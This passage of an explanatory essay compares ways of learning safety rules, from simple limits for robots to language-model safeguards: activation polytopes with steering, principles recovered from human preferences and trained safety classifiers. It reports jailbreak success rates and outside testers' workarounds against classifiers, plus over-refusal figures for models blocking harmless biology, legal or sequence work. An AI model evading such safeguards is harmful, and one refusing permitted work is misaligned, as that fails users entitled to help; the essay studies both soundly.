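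Recent experiments suggest that the accuracy lost by using a simple rule class depends mainly on the true rule. When Zhang and colleagues hid a single limit on a running robot's position, the learner that knew the rule's form placed the limit more accurately than the neural network did. By contrast, a learner restricted to a single upright box would represent a diagonal obstacle poorly however much data it had.

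Results from image classifiers suggest that a more accurate network can be harder to check by machine. Ladner and colleagues report figures for networks trained so that verifiers can prove their answers stable when someone slightly alters the pixels. On one standard set of small photographs, with the smaller of two alterations, widening the network raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%. But the share of test images with a correct answer that the verifier could prove stable fell from 66.0% to 60.3%, and the share of queries that timed out rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. With the larger alteration, the wider network gained about half a percentage point of accuracy and lost about one point of proven stability. On a second set of photographs, it did slightly better on both measures, but the share of queries that timed out still rose, from 2.4% to 4.0%.

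Critics of Rudin's position can also argue that a readable rule may use inadequate features. A rule that limits average speed and average distance to people is easy to read, but a robot that slows down near people can have the same averages as one that speeds up. Readability may make this worse if the manager approves the rule because both terms are familiar. Experts in the study by Siu and colleagues were overconfident, which suggests that this risk is real, although they were reading temporal formulas and not simple limits.

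A rule is hardest to read when its inputs mean nothing to the reader. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, consists of 3,072 numbers. A box with a lower and an upper limit on each number would be a simple rule in form, but nobody could tell from the limits whether it forbade driving near people. Rudin still includes computer vision among the areas where readable models could replace black boxes.

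In the warehouse, the designer could use a network to estimate the distance to the nearest person from the camera image, and a readable rule to set the speed limit from that estimate. The manager could check the rule at a glance, but would still need evidence that the network's estimate was close to the real distance.

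## Does the same choice arise for language models?

Suppose the warehouse also has a language model that answers questions from staff, and it must not explain how to run a press with its guard open. This rule applies to text, so it can't be written in terms of a few measurements like speed and distance. A learner has to infer what the rule forbids from example answers. Researchers have tried representing such rules as linear limits, written principles and neural networks.

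The operators' logs were demonstrations of permitted behaviour only, whereas people label a language model's answers as safe or unsafe, or pick the better of two. With both safe and unsafe labels, a rule that forbids nothing no longer fits the data, and the learner doesn't need to assume anything about anyone's goals.

Comparisons reveal less about a prohibition. If a supervisor prefers answer A to answer B, both may be acceptable or both may be forbidden. The usual model of such data gives each answer a score r and sets

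P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Adding 5 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons alone, however many there are, can't determine the score below which an answer is forbidden.

The earlier difficulty with expressing rules about the order of events mostly disappears for language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its state is all the text so far. A rule on the current state can therefore depend on the order of events, unlike a rule on the robot's position.

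### A polytope inside the model

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) start from Lindner and colleagues' argument that any mixture of safe policies is safe under linear limits. They can't compute the convex hull of the safe examples, because the time required grows too fast with the number of dimensions. Their inputs are a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, and two of their three models have 4,096 of these per layer. So they fit a polytope, a region with flat sides, to separate answers labelled safe from those labelled unsafe. This loses the hull's guarantee of safety, because the polytope may include forbidden answers that nobody labelled.

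The method has three parts:

1. An encoder turns the activations h of one layer into 16,384 features, f = max(0, Wh + b).
2. Each side of the polytope, or *facet*, is a linear limit φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ. A text counts as safe if it meets every limit.
3. Training pushes safe examples inside all the facets by a margin, and each unsafe example outside at least one.

The rule is linear in the features but not in the activations. The program learns the encoder's weights, about 67 million of them, together with the facets, so the hypothesis class is much closer to a small neural network than to a budget rule like x + y ≤ 8.

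To enforce the rule, the program checks the activations before the model chooses each token. If they lie outside the polytope, the program searches for the smallest change that brings them back inside, and the model continues from the changed activations. The search takes 100 small steps that balance the size of the change against a penalty for violations, so the changed activations may still lie outside the polytope.

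Chen and colleagues tested this steering against nine methods of provoking harmful answers. They also measured general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

| Model | Successful attacks, before | Successful attacks, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
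| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

MMLU scores can stay unchanged under steering even if the learned prohibition is inaccurate. When the researchers used the same polytopes to replace suspect tokens with "Sorry", Ministral's score fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the other two models lost at most 1.5 points. Ministral's polytope must have classified many harmless exam questions as unsafe, and steering hid the error because the model could usually still answer. Steering also made Ministral produce incoherent text under many attacks. Such text gives an attacker little help, so a low attack success rate does not mean that the model refused sensibly.

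A neural classifier of similar size, trained on the same activations, distinguished safe from unsafe answers more accurately than the polytope, at 97.3% against 91.2% for Llama2, 92.9% against 90.8% for Ministral and 87.6% against 84.0% for Qwen2. But more attacks succeeded when the program steered with this classifier, on average about 5% for Llama2, 41% for Ministral and 16% for Qwen2. The polytope's flat sides may give steering a clearer direction back to safety, but the two learners also had different training objectives, so the shape of the rule may not fully explain the difference.

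To learn what the facets detect, Chen and colleagues trained a polytope on BeaverTails, a dataset of 330,000 sentences in 14 categories of harm, without showing it the categories. They then hid words and measured how each facet's response changed. One facet responded most to bullying, another to kidnapping, and a third mainly to sexual content. Others responded to several subjects. Without the encoder, a single facet was strongly associated with eight categories. These associations are relative, because the researchers rescaled them so that the best facet for each category scored 1, however weak the link. Many facets rarely responded to anything in the training data.

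### Principles in words

In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process and recover a list from people's choices between pairs of answers:

1. A language model sees two answers and the one people preferred, and proposes reasons in words, such as a preference for the more polite answer.
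2. The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group.
3. A model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first answer, the second, or "not relevant".
4. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, and those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

The 10% threshold works better for general preferences than for rare prohibitions. Suppose 5 of 1,000 pairs include an answer that explains how to defeat a machine guard, and people reject that answer every time. A principle against such answers would be right in all five cases, but the program would discard it unless the designer lowered the threshold. The principles that the program keeps only state which of two answers to select, so they aren't bans either.

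On artificial data from three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, the learned lists often came close to the originals. A harder test used human judgments with every choice reversed, so GPT-4o, the judging model, had to go against its usual choices. Findeis and colleagues learned a list from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without the list and 66% with it. With 324 pairs for learning and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%. When the choices were not reversed, the list made almost no difference, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of them.

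A principle that reproduces people's choices may not be one they meant to follow. In two large datasets, the principle of selecting an overly long answer matched 57% and 58% of the choices it applied to. This may be only a habit, like the drone's gliding.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), the main follow-up, argues that a list of principles is not yet a rule because it doesn't determine what to do when principles conflict. Suppose two principles favour answer A and a third, more reliable one favours B. A majority vote selects A, while a rule that follows the most reliable principle selects B. Given the same principles, a language model and a majority vote chose the same answer only 73% of the time.

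Choosing how principles may be combined therefore means choosing a second hypothesis class. A designer might insist on a small decision tree because people can follow it, but that largely rules out majority voting before the designer has seen any data. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number d of principles. With 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 leaves, while a fixed order of priority needs only 59.

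The table shows the share of new human choices that each method reproduced, averaged over three datasets and six sets of models. The refined principles come from a procedure that discards weak proposals early and rewrites borderline ones using cases where they failed.

| Who or what applies the principles | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
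| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model probably did better than the majority vote partly because it filled gaps in the list with its own preferences. Refinement nearly eliminated this difference, but even the best combination got about a third of people's choices wrong, compared with half for guessing.

Other recent methods check each principle more strictly before keeping it. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) refines criteria for each pair until they explain the choice, then compresses them into a core set. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar method to generated images and keeps only criteria from which a model can recover the original choice. Neither check shows that people chose for those reasons. *RLBFF* (2025) uses better evidence because it extracts yes-or-no principles from comments people wrote about the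 answers and requires a supporting passage for each. When no passage was required, the extracting model often invented principles.

Yes-or-no rules are also closer to prohibitions. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that a written ban is easier to verify than a preference, because one can check whether an answer contains the banned content. The argument is plausible for clear cases, but the paper does not test it. Clifford and colleagues found that different models agreed about 83% of the time on whether a principle applied to a pair. Their principles were preferences, so models might agree more often about bans.

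### Trained classifiers

Laboratories mainly use neural networks as reward models or safety classifiers. A reward model learns the score r from comparisons, and the laboratory then trains the language model to earn high scores. This training mixes any prohibition with other preferences in the language model's weights, much as safety and reward were mixed in the robot's Q-values. A safety classifier stays separate from the language model and can block an answer while the model is writing it.

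Anthropic's classifiers also start from a constitution, but people write it in advance. A language model uses it to generate examples of permitted and forbidden exchanges, and a network learns to tell the two apart. The constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

An earlier version had one classifier for questions and another for answers. The answer classifier could not express a rule about how an answer relates to its question. "Tape the switch down" is harmless advice about a desk lamp and dangerous advice about a press guard, but a classifier that receives only the answer must treat both cases alike. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the question and answer together. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts with the older design and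 2 in 226,000 with the new one. The rate fell by about half, although two failures are too few to measure the new rate precisely.

A label that marks a whole exchange as harmful doesn't identify which part is harmful, just as knowing that a long route breaks a rule doesn't identify where it does so. In their attack experiments, Chen and colleagues labelled every token of an unsafe answer as unsafe, including any harmless opening words. Cunningham and colleagues instead give more weight to the tokens in each exchange that already look most harmful, so a harmless opening has little influence on training.

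The final system runs in two stages. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the protected model's activations, checks all traffic. It passes about 5.5% of that traffic to a fine-tuned language model, and the system combines the two scores. In a month of background tests on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. This figure includes correct flags, so the system would wrongly refuse at most that share of traffic. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts.

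The first version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Most of the apparent improvement since then can't be due to the two-stage design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuild of the older system flagged only 0.073%.

An average over all traffic can hide frequent refusals in one field. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, that Anthropic had cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. If the change removed only mistaken blocks, about 85% or more of the earlier blocks were mistakes. Otherwise, Anthropic also relaxed the rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards have a deliberately wide margin and still block some harmless uses. They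 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but were more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

When *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening biological sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of harmless sequences and 82.8% of toxins, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The refusals may have come from the model's training rather than a separate classifier. Either way, a researcher who works with such sequences may be refused far more often than one time in 2,000.

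### Do repeated runs return the same rule?

Two runs with similar accuracy may have learned different prohibitions. Two classifiers that each classify 90% of answers correctly can disagree on 20% of them, if they never misclassify the same answer.

For the polytope, even the number of facets depends on how training starts. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate polytope for each BeaverTails category. With random starting directions on a small model, the best number of facets ranged from 5 to 25, and for some categories the extra facets mostly duplicated others. They then took features and starting directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. With these, two facets were best for 10 of the 14 categories, though average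 accuracy was slightly lower, at 86.8% compared with 88.4%. On a larger model, two facets were best for 12 categories, and accuracy was between 95% and 99% in those they tested.

Language models can derive different written principles from the same data. When Clifford and colleagues tested two models, the resulting lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices, but one emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while the other emphasised practical advice and inviting the user to say more. Models can also apply the same principle differently. When two models both rated an unrefined principle as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time, compared with 80.5% when the same model was asked twice. Refining the principles raised agreement between models by only about one percentage point.

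There is less evidence about neural classifiers. Across five training runs on Llama2, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.2 points for Chen and colleagues' smaller network, 2.7 for the polytope and 7.3 for a deeper network. Accuracy was therefore not consistently less stable for wider classes, but these figures don't show whether the runs forbade the same answers.

### New kinds of input

The polytope did worst against an attack method that the researchers kept out of training. Before steering, this attack succeeded on 60% of attempts against Llama2 and on all attempts against Ministral and Qwen2. Steering reduced the success rate to 2% for Llama2 and 14% for Ministral, but it stayed at 100% for Qwen2. Across the other eight methods, Qwen2's average was below 1%, although training had used only three of them. Uehara and colleagues tested their polytopes only on data like the training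 data, so their high accuracy doesn't show whether the polytopes would also fail on some unfamiliar cases.

Neural classifiers can fail in a similar way. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. It caught 85% of violations in one collection and blocked 9% of harmless cases. On attempts to misdirect agents that use software tools, it caught only 54% and blocked 10% of harmless cases. The classifier had learned categories of harmful content, which cover only some of the ways an agent can break a policy.

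A shift in subject matter can also cause too many refusals. In one set of tests on legal text, *Poly-Guard* (2025) measured false-positive rates of 60% for the larger version of Llama Guard 3 and 63% for Llama Guard 4. The first Llama Guard had a rate of zero, but that alone doesn't show it was accurate, because a classifier that never blocks anything would have the same rate.

The main question for written principles is whether another model can apply them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the list that helped GPT-4o follow reversed preferences, while Claude models could use such a list with some loss of accuracy. Findeis and colleagues also found that lists learned from one person or group did not transfer well to another with different preferences. The tests used everyday preferences, so they don't show whether a learned list would catch a new kind of dangerous answer.

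None of these studies trains all three classes on the same labelled answers and compares them on new kinds of input. The closest ones compare two classes at a time. Cunningham and colleagues set their linear probe and two fine-tuned language models to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks in about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work had not been used in training. It did better than the smaller language model and nearly as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the larger model worked better than either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of the two language models. Findeis and colleagues found that a written list outperformed a fine-tuned reward model when data were scarce, but they expect a reward model with plenty of data might do better.

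### Who can audit the result?

A facet is simple in form, but it has 16,384 weights on features that nobody defined. An auditor can see which facet blocked an answer and collect other texts that cross it. This helps explain past decisions, but it doesn't show what the facet will block next. A box with limits on thousands of pixel values has the same problem.

Sparse features make a reward model only partly readable. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a linear reward model on them, and four of its ten most important features for judging truthfulness clearly concerned whether a statement was correct. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) had too many features for people to interpret, so it used GPT-4o to describe them from texts that activated them. An auditor who reads those descriptions relies on a second model's account of the first, which is close to the practice Rudin criticises.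 The linear form makes the rule easier to compute and steer with, but it doesn't make the rule readable.

Anyone can read a written list, and the warehouse manager could strike out a principle that rewards padding. But the manager can't tell from the list alone how a model will apply it. With a majority vote, the manager can check the last step by counting the votes, but a model still casts them. Clifford and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating the list together with whatever applies it. They mainly measured how many choices the system reproduced, and they acknowledge that they did not measure how well people understand the lists.

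An auditor could read the constitution for Anthropic's classifiers but not the boundary that the network learned from it. A formal proof is unlikely to help, since these classifiers are far larger than networks that today's verifiers already can't handle. Auditors therefore have to rely on testing, which requires access to the system. British and American government institutes, among others, have tested versions of it. Outside experts also found workarounds in an intermediate version that the paid testers had not found.
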